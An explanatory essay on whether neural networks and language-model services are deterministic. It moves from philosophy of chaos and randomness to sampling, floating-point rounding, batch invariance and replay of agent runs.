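# Are deep neural networks deterministic? How to tell, and what unpredictability and complexity imply

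## Deterministic, random and chaotic processes

A deep neural network is a mathematical function consisting of many simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights to fit examples, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. A language model is a neural network that takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. The program running the network picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, producing an answer one token at a time.

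That arithmetic involves no chance, yet a chatbot often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. The AI company Thinking Machines noted this about ChatGPT in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* and explained that the program usually picks each token at random, with better odds for tokens with higher scores. But the answers can still vary when users turn off this random choice and have the program always take the top-scoring token. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS reported that this also happens in SGLang, a program for running language models, and attributed most of the variation to the other users' requests that the computer is handling at the same time.

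Whether such a system is deterministic depends on what "deterministic" means, and ordinary talk mixes several meanings. Philosophers and physicists separated these meanings for clocks, atoms and the weather long before chatbots existed, and their distinctions apply to neural networks almost unchanged.

### What the three words mean

A process is deterministic when its complete state and any outside input allow exactly one next state. Philosophers of science call this unique evolution. In *Determinism and Indeterminism*, Bishop compares it to a film in which the same frames follow whenever it is restarted from the same frame. For example, Newton's equations give a frictionless pendulum the same swing whenever it starts with the same position and velocity.

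The word "complete" matters because a deterministic process can look random when the record of its state leaves something out. A clock's pendulum moves left through the lowest point of its swing on one pass and right on the next. Someone who recorded only its position would see the same entry followed by two different motions, and might conclude that the pendulum moves at random, when the record is only missing its velocity.

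The record can also omit influences from outside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would stay, because the starlight had not yet entered the solar system. Any claim that a system is deterministic therefore presupposes a system boundary, which separates what counts as the system's state and inputs from uncontrolled circumstances.

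A process is random, or stochastic, when the same complete state and the same inputs allow several outcomes, each with a probability. Radioactive decay is the usual example. Of two iodine-131 nuclei that are identical in every respect that standard physics recognises, one may decay within the hour and the other next month. Theory can predict only the probability of decay, which is 50% within about eight days.

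Even this example may not be random. On the orthodox reading of quantum mechanics, as Bishop explains, systems in the same state before a measurement can yield different outcomes. But the pilot-wave theories pioneered by Louis de Broglie and David Bohm are deterministic and also agree with the experiments. In these theories, a wave steers each particle along one definite path. So it is hard to name a natural process that is indisputably random.

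"Not deterministic" and "random" don't mean quite the same thing. In 2003 the philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. By Norton's analysis, Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, and they assign no probabilities to these outcomes. Philosophers still disagree about whether the dome is a proper Newtonian system. The example hardly matters for computers, but it explains why the definition of "random" has to mention probabilities.

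A chaotic process is deterministic and bounded, never settles into a repeating cycle, and makes tiny differences grow exponentially on average. However sensitive the process is, each exact starting point has only one future. Some popular accounts claim that chaos refutes determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) attributes much of that confusion to equating determinism with predictability.

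Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on a precise definition of chaos, and every candidate has counterexamples. The requirement that the process be bounded rules out cases such as repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.1, starting at 0.5. Two nearby starting values move apart exponentially and no value ever repeats, but nobody would call the process chaotic, because the numbers just grow without limit.

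### A chaotic rule in one line

The logistic map needs nothing more than a pocket calculator. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it by x' = 4x(1 − x), and repeat. The result always lies between 0 and 1 again. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one millionth:

| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.000020 |
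| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.000454 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.026440 |
| 16 | 0.582565 | 0.511438 | 0.071127 |
| 17 | 0.972732 | 0.999477 | 0.026744 |
| 18 | 0.106097 | 0.002092 | 0.104005 |
| 19 | 0.379361 | 0.008351 | 0.371010 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.908659 |

For the first ten steps, the runs are nearly indistinguishable. By step 20, one value is near the top of the range and the other is near the bottom, and from then on, knowing one run doesn't help you guess the other.

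The gap does not grow at every step. It shrank to less than half its size between steps 16 and 17 because both runs were near 0.5 at step 16. One step of the map multiplies a very small gap by |4 − 8x|, the steepness of the curve 4x(1 − x) at that point. This factor is almost 4 when x is near 0 or 1 and almost 0 when x is near 0.5.

A change of variable gives the average growth factor. If x is written as sin²θ, where θ is an angle, then 4x(1 − x) equals 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which is sin²(2θ). Each step of the map therefore doubles the angle, and with it the gap between two neighbouring angles. The gap between the two values of x grows unevenly, but it also doubles per step on average. The Lyapunov exponent is the natural logarithm of this average growth factor, here ln 2, or about 0.693. Neighbouring values separate if the exponent is positive and converge if it is negative. Twenty doublings multiply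 a gap by 1,048,576, so a difference of one millionth reaches order one after about twenty steps, as it did in the table.

The growth has to stop there, because no two numbers between 0 and 1 can be further apart than 1. The map stretches each half of the interval over the whole of it, folding the upper half back over the lower in reverse, like a baker folding dough. Many writers on chaos regard this combination of stretching and folding as its defining feature. Scientists more often define chaos by a positive Lyapunov exponent, which is convenient but needs care outside mathematics. The exponent strictly concerns infinitely small differences over an unlimited time, and with a finite set of noisy measurements one can fit an exponential to almost any growth. Researchers who look for chaos in neural networks have the same difficulty.

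### Numbers that only look random

Programs use random-looking numbers for games, simulations, and sampling tokens from a language model. These numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic rule whose output passes statistical tests for randomness.

A small example shows how this works. The rule takes a whole number from 0 to 15, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then 7 again, after which the series repeats. The series looks jumbled at first glance, and it passes the simplest test of randomness, that every number should appear equally often. It fails the next test because even and odd numbers always alternate.

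Serious generators have vastly more possible states and pass long batteries of such tests, but in two respects they are no different from the toy. The starting number, or seed, fixes every number that follows, so the same seed always gives the same series. And a generator with finitely many states must at some point come back to a state it has already been in, and from there it can only go round again. (The same holds, strictly speaking, for the logistic map on a computer that keeps a fixed number of digits. True chaos, which never repeats, belongs to the mathematics.)

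Whether the output of a good generator is random depends on which of two meanings of "random" is intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* treats chance as a property of a process, and randomness as a property of a sequence of outcomes, however it was produced. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov made the second idea exact by defining a sequence as random if it has no description much shorter than itself. Counting shows that most sequences are random in this sense. There are half as many strings of 99 binary digits as there are of 100, so at most half of all 100-digit strings can have a description one digit shorter, and at most one in 1,024 can have a description ten digits shorter.

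A million digits from a pseudo-random generator are not random by Kolmogorov's standard, because the rule and seed that describe them fit on a page. The digits pass the tests statisticians usually apply, but they would fail a test that tried every seed. A chance process can also produce an orderly sequence, as when a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row. When engineers ask whether a language model is random, they usually mean the process that generates the output, and how random the output looks is at best indirect evidence about that process.

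### Why a fixed outcome need not be predictable

A process is predictable for an observer who has enough knowledge and computing power to say in advance what will happen. Most people associate the word "deterministic" with predictability. The association goes back at least to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can analyze all this information. To such an intelligence, Laplace wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". In 1982 the philosopher Karl Popper went further in *The Open Universe* and defined determinism in terms of predictability.

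It seems much better to let "deterministic" describe a process and "predictable" describe the relation between the process and someone trying to forecast it. Popper's choice does have an advantage, because people can check a prediction but can't directly observe that a state "allows exactly one" successor. But it would make the toy generator above deterministic for a reader who knows the rule and not for a reader who has only seen the numbers, even though the process is the same. A faster computer would also make some processes deterministic that weren't before.

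The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism states that, for humans and other finite agents, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". Laplace's intelligence is not a counterexample, because it has unlimited powers and in effect looks at the universe from outside. An intelligence that is part of the world could not have the computing power to predict the whole future of a world like ours, and it may be unable to predict even a small part of the world if that part is chaotic. Bishop likewise concludes that predictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a law of nature to be deterministic.

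The logistic map's outcome is fixed by its rule and starting value, but in practice it can't be predicted far ahead. If an observer knows the rule perfectly but the starting value only to six decimal places, the forecast is worthless after about twenty steps. Measuring the starting value a million times more precisely, to twelve places, extends the forecast by about twenty steps. Each further decimal place adds a little over three steps, so a forecast for step 1,000 requires the starting value to about 300 decimal places. No instrument comes close to that precision for any physical quantity.

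Chaotic systems can be predicted for a limited time, and the encyclopedia's entry on chaos calls the idea that they are simply unpredictable a myth. The atmosphere is chaotic, yet tomorrow's weather forecast is useful. Forecasters run their model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and if it rains in 30 per cent of the runs, they announce a 30 per cent chance of rain. Chaos limits how far ahead a system can be predicted, and that limit depends on the quality of the data. It is also much further off in some states of the system than in others, just as the gap between the two runs above shrank whenever they passed near 0.5.

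The opposite case, a random process that is predictable in aggregate, is at least as common. On the orthodox view, radioactive decay is random, and nobody can say when a particular nucleus of radioactive iodine will decay. But after one half-life, the number remaining from a million such nuclei will be within 0.2% of 500,000 (between 499,000 and 501,000) about 95 times in 100. A language model that samples its tokens at random may be similar. An observer may be unable to predict the wording of its next answer but still able to predict quite accurately how often it will refuse a certain kind of request.

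### What outputs alone can reveal

*Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (Werndl, 2009) showed that in many cases even a long record of outputs cannot prove that a process is random. Two descriptions are observationally equivalent if they have the same possible observed values and give every sequence of those values the same probability. A deterministic description gets its probabilities from a probability distribution over possible starting states, since the observer does not know the actual one.

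The result depends on how observation works. A physical system typically has infinitely many possible states, but an instrument distinguishes only finitely many readings, so each reading stands for a great many states. Those states can lead to different readings at the next step. The same problem arose with the pendulum when its velocity was missing, but here there is no way to complete the record.

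Suppose we record each value of x in the logistic map as 0 if it is below one half and 1 if it is above. The run from 0.3 then reads 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1. If the starting value is picked at random, with each region weighted by the share of time the map spends there in the long run, the record has exactly the statistics of a fair coin, and each entry is independent of all the earlier ones. The apparent randomness comes from the far decimals of the starting value, because each doubling of the angle reveals one more of its binary digits. The run from 0.300001 gives the same first twenty entries and differs at the twenty-first.

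In a later handbook chapter, *Determinism and Indeterminism*, Werndl observed the same map more finely. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had used the map as a very simple model of temperature, so Werndl treated its values as temperatures in London from 0 to 30 degrees and divided that range into eight bands. Whichever band today's temperature is in, tomorrow's can be in only two, each with a probability of one half. A random process can have the same eight bands and the same odds, with each outcome depending only on the one before it (a Markov process). This process gives the same predictions as the deterministic map, so nobody could tell the two apart from a record of the bands, however long.

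From the 1960s onwards, mathematicians found, to general surprise, that ordinary deterministic systems can produce perfect coin tosses when observed in the right way. Examples include Newtonian models of hard balls that collide with one another, and of a billiard ball on a table with rounded obstacles. Other examples are contrived. For every random process there is a matching deterministic system whose state already contains the entire sequence of past and future outcomes and which merely outputs them one by one. Werndl calls that construction a cheat.

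A better objection is that the apparent randomness comes entirely from the coarse readings. A record of which quarter of the billiard table the ball is in every thirty seconds looks random, but a record of which two-centimetre square it is in ten times a second shows its path clearly. Werndl's theorems partly support this objection. Independent events, such as coin tosses, cannot match such a system at every level of precision, because fine enough observations show that each state constrains the next. But for any precision short of perfection, there is a Markov process that matches the deterministic system to within that precision, although finer observations may require a different one.

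Apparent randomness also doesn't prove chaos. For example, if a point moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at every step, the motion is not chaotic, because points that start close together stay close together forever. But if an observer records only which section of the circle the point is in, a single reading is often compatible with several possible next readings, each with a definite probability.

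Philosophers disagree about what these theorems imply. Patrick Suppes concluded that no observation can refute either determinism or the belief in chance. John Winnie objected that the deterministic description is better because only it would remain adequate however much instruments improved. Werndl rejected both positions in 2009 because the choice also depends on the kind of phenomenon and on what fundamental physics suggests. The handbook chapter adds that a deterministic model can gain support from a well-confirmed theory to which it belongs. For example, observations of the planets support Galileo's account of falling bodies on Earth, although that account does not cover planets, because Newton's theory covers both. More statistics of the same sort do not help to decide between the descriptions. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions*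 (Werndl, 2011) extended the results to processes that run continuously, and concluded that there is no general difference between the probability distributions of the two kinds of model that could favour one over the other.

Differing answers from a language model are therefore weak evidence about whether it is deterministic. A hundred different replies to the same question could equally have come from a truly random process, a pseudo-random generator whose seed nobody recorded, or a deterministic calculation in which something other than the question changed between runs.

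But the people who run a language model are much better placed than Werndl's observer in London. They know the rule, because they have the program and the weights. In principle, they can also rerun the calculation from exactly the same state, because the state of a digital computer is a finite string of bits that an engineer can save and restore. No one can do this with the atmosphere, and physicists only approximate it when they build a machine that controls a coin toss so closely that the coin lands the same way each time.

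We can ask five separate questions about such a system: whether its complete state and inputs fix the outcome, whether someone can get the same outcome again under stated conditions, whether small changes grow, whether a given observer can predict the outcome, and whether anyone can explain it. For the logistic map, the state fixes the outcome, and the same program on the same computer will reproduce it. Small changes grow, and an observer who knows the starting value to six decimals can predict only about twenty steps. One line of trigonometry explains the outcome. For a language model, even the answer to the first question depends on what one counts as part of the system.

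## How trained weights fix an output, and where the system ends

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far the weights fix an output. Suppose its vocabulary has only two tokens, "1" and "2", and it uses the last two tokens of the text to score each as the possible next token. The text so far is "1 2", so the input is the pair of numbers (1, 2).

The network has two layers with two units each. A unit multiplies each incoming number by one of its weights and adds up the products. In the first layer, called the hidden layer, a unit whose sum is negative outputs zero instead.

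| Unit | Weights | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | (1, −1) | 1 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Hidden unit 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score for "1" | (1, 2) | 1 × 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3.0 |
| Score for "2" | (−1, 1) | (−1) × 0 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two scores are called logits, and one run of the calculation from input to output is called a forward pass. With these weights, the input (1, 2) gives logits of 3.0 and 1.5 every time, which can be checked by hand.

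A large language model still computes its output by arithmetic with fixed weights, but it has billions of them and represents each token by a long list of numbers. Such models have between 6 and about 100 layers, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026). The layers also contain a step called attention, which makes the numbers for one token depend on those for earlier tokens.

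### From scores to a token

The program running the model still has to pick a token. It usually starts by turning the logits into probabilities. It divides each logit z by a setting called the temperature, T, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

At temperature 1, e³ is about 20.09 and e^1.5 about 4.48, so token "1" has probability 20.09/24.57, or 0.818, and token "2" has 0.182. At temperature 0.5, the logits double to 6 and 3, and the probabilities become 0.953 and 0.047. A lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely.

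No step so far involves chance, so the same input gives the same probabilities each time. Outputting probabilities doesn't by itself make a language model random, just as listing odds doesn't make a printed betting table random. It is why people sometimes call these models "probabilistic".

With greedy decoding, the program takes the token with the highest logit, here "1". Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero. Sampling divides the logits by the temperature, which is undefined at zero, so programs treat a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the top token. They also need a rule for exact ties, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

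With sampling, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.818 gives token "1" and any other draw gives token "2", so a draw of 0.90 gives "2". At temperature 0.5, the cutoff rises to 0.953, and the same draw gives "1".

The draw normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, so the seed fixes it. The toy generator described earlier (multiply by 5, add 3, keep the remainder after division by 16) can supply the draws if we divide its numbers by 16. Seed 7 gives 6, so the draw is 0.375 and the token is "1". Seed 12 gives 15, so the draw is 0.9375 and the token is "2". Everyone who uses seed 12 with these weights, this input and temperature 1 will get "2".

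A language model that samples its tokens is therefore a deterministic function of the weights, the input, the settings and the random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, writes sampling in this form. The program adds a separate random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the logits are 3.0 and 1.5 and the random numbers are 0.2 and 2.0, the totals are 3.2 and 3.5, so the program picks token "2". It draws the random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, so that each token is picked with exactly its assigned probability.

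This form lets us keep the random numbers and change something else. In *Gumbel Machine* (2026), researchers took a piece of student writing and worked out random numbers that would have led a model to produce it. They then changed the target score in the prompt and ran the model again with the same random numbers. The new text moved towards the new score but stayed close to the original. The researchers could hold the randomness constant because it came from outside the network.

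The two sampling methods give each token the same probability, but the same seed can produce a different token with each, so a seed determines the output only in combination with the program that uses it.

### Would physical randomness change this?

An engineer could replace the pseudo-random generator with a device that measures radioactive decay or electrical noise. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered a "digital computer with a random element", which has an instruction to throw a die and store the result.

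The network would still turn each input into the same logits, and the program would still turn each draw into the same token. The engineer could repeat the answer exactly by keeping a list of the draws, but could no longer regenerate that list from a short starting number, or seed.

If we count the device as part of the computer, the stored bits no longer fix the next token. Whether the computer is then truly random depends on the physics of the device and, for radioactive decay, on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Users would probably never notice the change. Turing pointed out that we cannot normally tell by observing a machine whether it has a random element, since a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π looks much the same.

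### Each token becomes part of the next input

Once the program has added its token to the text, the toy network's input changes from (1, 2) to (2, 1) if the token was "1", and to (2, 2) if it was "2". The weights are the same in both cases, but the logits aren't:

| First draw | First token | New input | New logits | Probability of "1" | Second draw | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
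| 0.50 | "1" | (2, 1) | 4.0 and 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.90 | "1" |
| 0.90 | "2" | (2, 2) | 4.0 and 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.90 | "2" |

The second draw is 0.90 in both rows but picks different tokens, because the first token moved the dividing line. One text reads "1 2 1 1" and the other "1 2 2 2". The toy network uses only the last two tokens, so this difference stops affecting its output once the same two tokens follow in both texts. A real language model takes in the whole conversation, up to some limit, so a changed token remains part of every later input.

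The effect can determine whether a task succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, gave the model Qwen3-32B the same programming task twice at temperature zero. The task was to add a small feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens of the two outputs were identical. At the 94th, one output continued with searching for a particular piece of code and the other with checking the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

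The model did no sampling because the temperature was zero, and it had not yet used any tools when the texts diverged. The weights and the prompt were the same, so something else in the computation must have differed between the runs.

### Drawing the boundary

Another machine in Turing's paper is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone outside stops it with a lever. A small table lists the wheel's next position for each combination of its present position and the lever's. The machine is fully deterministic, but an observer who didn't know about the lever would see the wheel sometimes move on from a position and sometimes stay there. We can't say whether the wheel is deterministic until we decide whether the lever is one of the inputs.

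The same goes for a language model. Horace He of Thinking Machines listed four statements that sound contradictory and are all true:

1. Some operations on graphics chips, which do most of the arithmetic for language models, are not deterministic.
2. All the operations in a language model's forward pass are deterministic.
3. The forward pass of a server that runs a language model for many users can also be called deterministic.
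4. For anyone who uses that server, the results are not deterministic.

A chip can add up 100 numbers by giving one to each of 100 small processors and letting each add its number to a running total as soon as it is ready. The order then depends on which processor finishes first, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. The timing of the processors isn't among the bits that an engineer can save and restore, so in practice it lies outside the system. If the system included the chip's complete physical state, even this addition might have only one possible result.

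A forward pass normally contains no such races. Programmers can split up long sums in ways that keep the order of addition fixed, with almost no loss of speed. The same program on the same chip, given the same numbers in the same arrangement, produces the same logits to the last bit.

A server runs forward passes for many users at once by combining their requests into batches. Given exactly the same requests, according to He, it will always produce the same output. "The same" includes their timing, because two requests that arrive a moment further apart may end up in different batches. The server also stores intermediate results from earlier requests to avoid recalculating them, and these are part of its state too.

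If we define the system as one user's request, the same prompt with the same settings can produce different answers. Other people's requests affect the size of the batch the server processes, which can affect the rounding. Those requests are inputs to the server but come from outside the user's request, just as the starlight that kept Mary outdoors was outside the solar system a month before.

For this user, the service is not deterministic, but it needn't be random either, because the server may not have a fixed probability of being busy. Its load varies with the time of day and may jump when a news story breaks.

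Widening a system's boundary doesn't always make it deterministic, so determinism isn't a trivial property. If the wider boundary includes a physical source of randomness, the system may become random. If it includes all the users, the system's determinism depends on whether human behaviour is deterministic, which no engineer can settle by inspecting a server. In practice, the best boundary is one whose inputs somebody can record or hold fixed. That depends on who is asking, because an operator can log every request to the server, while a customer knows only their own.

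### A formal definition for one request

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, drew the system's boundary around a single request and defined deterministic inference ("inference" means running a trained model). By their definition, a server is deterministic if, under the same configuration, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state get logits that are identical to the last bit, and identical tokens at every position both answers reach. The sampler state is whatever the program needs to make its random choices, such as the current state of the random number generator.

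In symbols, let W be the configuration, which comprises the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect the values. Each request receives a series of pairs (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the bit pattern of all the logits and y is the chosen token. Call this series the request's view. Then for any two runs of the server under the same W, with one new request in each:

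if prompt₁ = prompt₂ and sampler₁ = sampler₂, then view₁ ≼ view₂ or view₂ ≼ view₁

The sign ≼ means that the series on the left equals the one on the right or is the beginning of it. The definition allows one series to be shorter because one run may have stopped earlier. If one request has received "1 1" and the other "1 1 2", they satisfy the definition as long as the logits behind the two shared tokens match. Answers of "1 1" and "1 2 2" violate it.

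The definition is stricter than most users need. If one run produces a logit of 3.0 and the other 3.0000002, the server doesn't meet it, even though both answers may read the same. The strictness makes sense because a difference too small to change one token might still change a later one.

The formula leaves out other users, which is its most important feature. The two runs may start from any state the server can reach, with any other requests under way and any stored results from earlier ones. The third statement from He is true because it counts the other requests as inputs. Qin and colleagues instead require that those requests make no difference. Engineers would have to build a server to meet this requirement, and ordinary servers don't meet it.

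Qin and colleagues point out that the definition requires neither correct answers nor progress. A server that always returned logits of zero and the first token in the vocabulary would count as deterministic, and so would a server that accepted requests and never answered them.

It also guarantees nothing when W changes. A new chip, software version or number format may give different logits, and a new model certainly will. Customers of a commercial service can't always tell when this happens. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for AI systems, treats running a prompt again a month later as a new experiment, because the models behind such services change over time.

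The same text can be a different input for two models, because a network receives text as tokens and models can split it differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into more tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### Agents, whose inputs come from the world

An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, and feeds the results back to it. Even on a perfectly deterministic server, an agent may act differently from one run to the next because its inputs can change. The search engine may return new pages, or a colleague may have answered an email since the last run. The current time can also be an input, as with an experimental setting that OpenAI (2026) added to its agent service in October, which regularly reminds the model of the time.

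Some of the state is easy to overlook, as Liu and Lu (2026) found in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without calling a language model, so any difference had to come from the rest of the system. They counted a run as reproduced if the printed output, the changes to the databases and the result of the final check all matched.

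With the recorded settings, including the seed, they reproduced 42 of the 71 runs. When they also reset the random generator before every step, they reproduced 68. The apps drew random numbers too, for example to set when a login expires. A seed fixes the whole series of numbers, but which one comes next depends on how far along the series the generator is, so the outcome depended on the generator's position at each step.

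In one case, Liu and Lu rebuilt the same final state in two ways. The printed output and all the database rows matched, but the generator positions and current login credentials differed. Liu and Lu then had both copies send the same request for a password-reset code, which did not use those credentials. The replies were the same, but the copies stored different codes. When Liu and Lu set the generators to the same position and left the credentials as they were, the stored codes matched. Two systems can therefore match on everything an ordinary check would compare and still be in different states.

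How often a run "repeats" also depends on what counts as its output. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text and compared only the databases and the final check, the figures rose to 66 and 70, so most of the large gap came from details such as expiry times. The remaining differences may or may not matter. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 made-up data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of the cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine a faulty record, but only one also called the tool for alerting a human, a difference that someone checking only the decisions would have missed.

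Engineers can reduce this problem by recording whatever crosses the system's boundary. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) identify three kinds of points where a second run can differ from the first: calls to the model, calls to tools, and decisions about which step comes next. Their program stores the input and output at each point and later replays the outputs. In a test with six recorded failures and simulated models, all 20 repetitions were identical.

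Playing back a recorded answer shows what the rest of the program does when the model gives that answer, but not whether the model would give it again. The method also breaks down if a step depends on something nobody recorded. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) gives the example of code that reads the computer's clock. Such code passes a lenient replay but fails a strict one.

### What to hold fixed

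Testing whether a system is deterministic requires first saying what stays the same between runs. That list grows when the system is defined more broadly, and fewer people can control everything on it.

| System | What to hold fixed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Single operation | The numbers and their format; the routine and the order in which it adds; the chip and software version | A programmer with access to the machine |
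| Forward pass | The above for every operation; the weights; the tokens; the size and arrangement of the batch | Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer |
| Server with all its requests | The above; every request and when it arrives; each request's sampling settings and generator state; stored results from earlier requests | The operator |
| One user's request | The configuration; the full prompt, including any instructions the provider adds; the sampling settings and generator state; and either the load and stored results or a server on which these make no difference | The user and operator together |
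| Agent | The above for every call to the model; the tools and their settings; the rules for interpreting answers and for stopping; memory, files and databases; search results, the clock and messages from people; the state of any other random generators | An experimenter with a simulated or recorded environment |

Khatchadourian distinguishes live reruns of an agent from controlled replays. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different result may come from the model or from the world. In a controlled replay, the tools return fixed responses, so changes in the world can't affect the result. A list of stored responses isn't enough, because the agent may make a request it didn't make before, and the experimenter needs a rule for responding to it. If the agent can change files or databases, the experimenter has to restore them to their original state before each run.

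People who run a model on their own computer can control most of the list. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed repeats its output exactly. Customers of commercial services have much less control, and some can no longer choose greedy decoding. The Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5* says that users must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. Anthropic warns that setting the temperature in a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

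Setting a seed doesn't always make answers repeatable either. OpenAI described its seed setting as a best effort without a guarantee, and added a code to each answer, the "system fingerprint", that changes when the company changes its server configuration. Microsoft's service has the same two features, and Microsoft warns that answers still quite commonly vary when both the seed and the fingerprint are the same.

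## Testing whether the same request gives the same answer

Identical requests can get different answers mainly because computers round as they add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent that places the point. This format can hold both very large and very small numbers in a few bits, but a sum often has more digits than the format can keep, so the computer rounds it.

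### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. So (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although the two are equal in ordinary arithmetic.

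Real formats are not much more precise than this one. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. FP16, also a 16-bit format, keeps eleven binary digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, slightly more than half that gap, so adding them together first brings the total to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap. FP32 gives the same total in both orders here, but not for every set of numbers.

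Longer sums have more possible results, depending on the order of addition. Thinking Machines took four numbers and their negatives, whose exact total is zero, and added them up in 10,000 random orders. This produced 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

### From a busy server to a different word

A busy server tends to process more requests in each batch. A graphics chip has many small processors, called cores, that work in parallel. When the batch is large, the program can give each core whole sums to compute. When the batch is small, there are too few sums to occupy every core, so a program written for speed splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results.

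In the three-digit example, a core that does the whole sum from left to right gets 1000. If one core holds the 1000 and another adds the two 4s, the total is 1010. Each arrangement gives the same total every time, but which one the program uses depends on the server's load.

Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got results identical to the last bit. In another test, the program calculated the first row of a product once by itself and once together with 2,047 other rows. Mathematically, the other rows should make no difference, but the two results differed by up to 1,669. Each number in the row was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each. Engineers say that such a routine lacks batch invariance, which means that a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests the computer processes with it.

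Stored results from earlier requests can have the same effect. Suppose the attention step has to sum over 128 tokens in four blocks of 32. If the server already has stored results for 80 of the tokens, some programs sum those 80 and the 48 new ones separately. The 80 take three blocks and the 48 take two, which changes the grouping and therefore the rounding.

These differences pass through the layers and reach the logits. With greedy decoding, they usually have no visible effect, because the top token is well ahead. But when the two best tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them, and the texts differ from that token on. A user had already described such swaps in *A question on determinism*, a 2021 thread on OpenAI's forum.

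Thinking Machines tested how often the same request gives different answers, using Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba. The model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

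Both continuations are true. Most of the 80 texts must have diverged later, since 992 answers continued the same way at the first point of difference. Two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the best evidence for the batch explanation, because the model and the prompt had not changed.

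### What people blamed before

Before September 2025, the usual explanation also involved rounding, but the rounding was thought to vary because cores add to a running total in whatever order they finish. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had believed this "like many others" and found the new account convincing.

Horace He rejected this explanation because, as described earlier, a forward pass normally contains no such races. The 1,000 repeated multiplications support this, since they gave identical results despite using floating-point numbers and many parallel cores. He adds that the problem isn't limited to graphics chips, because servers using ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips also give varying answers when the load varies.

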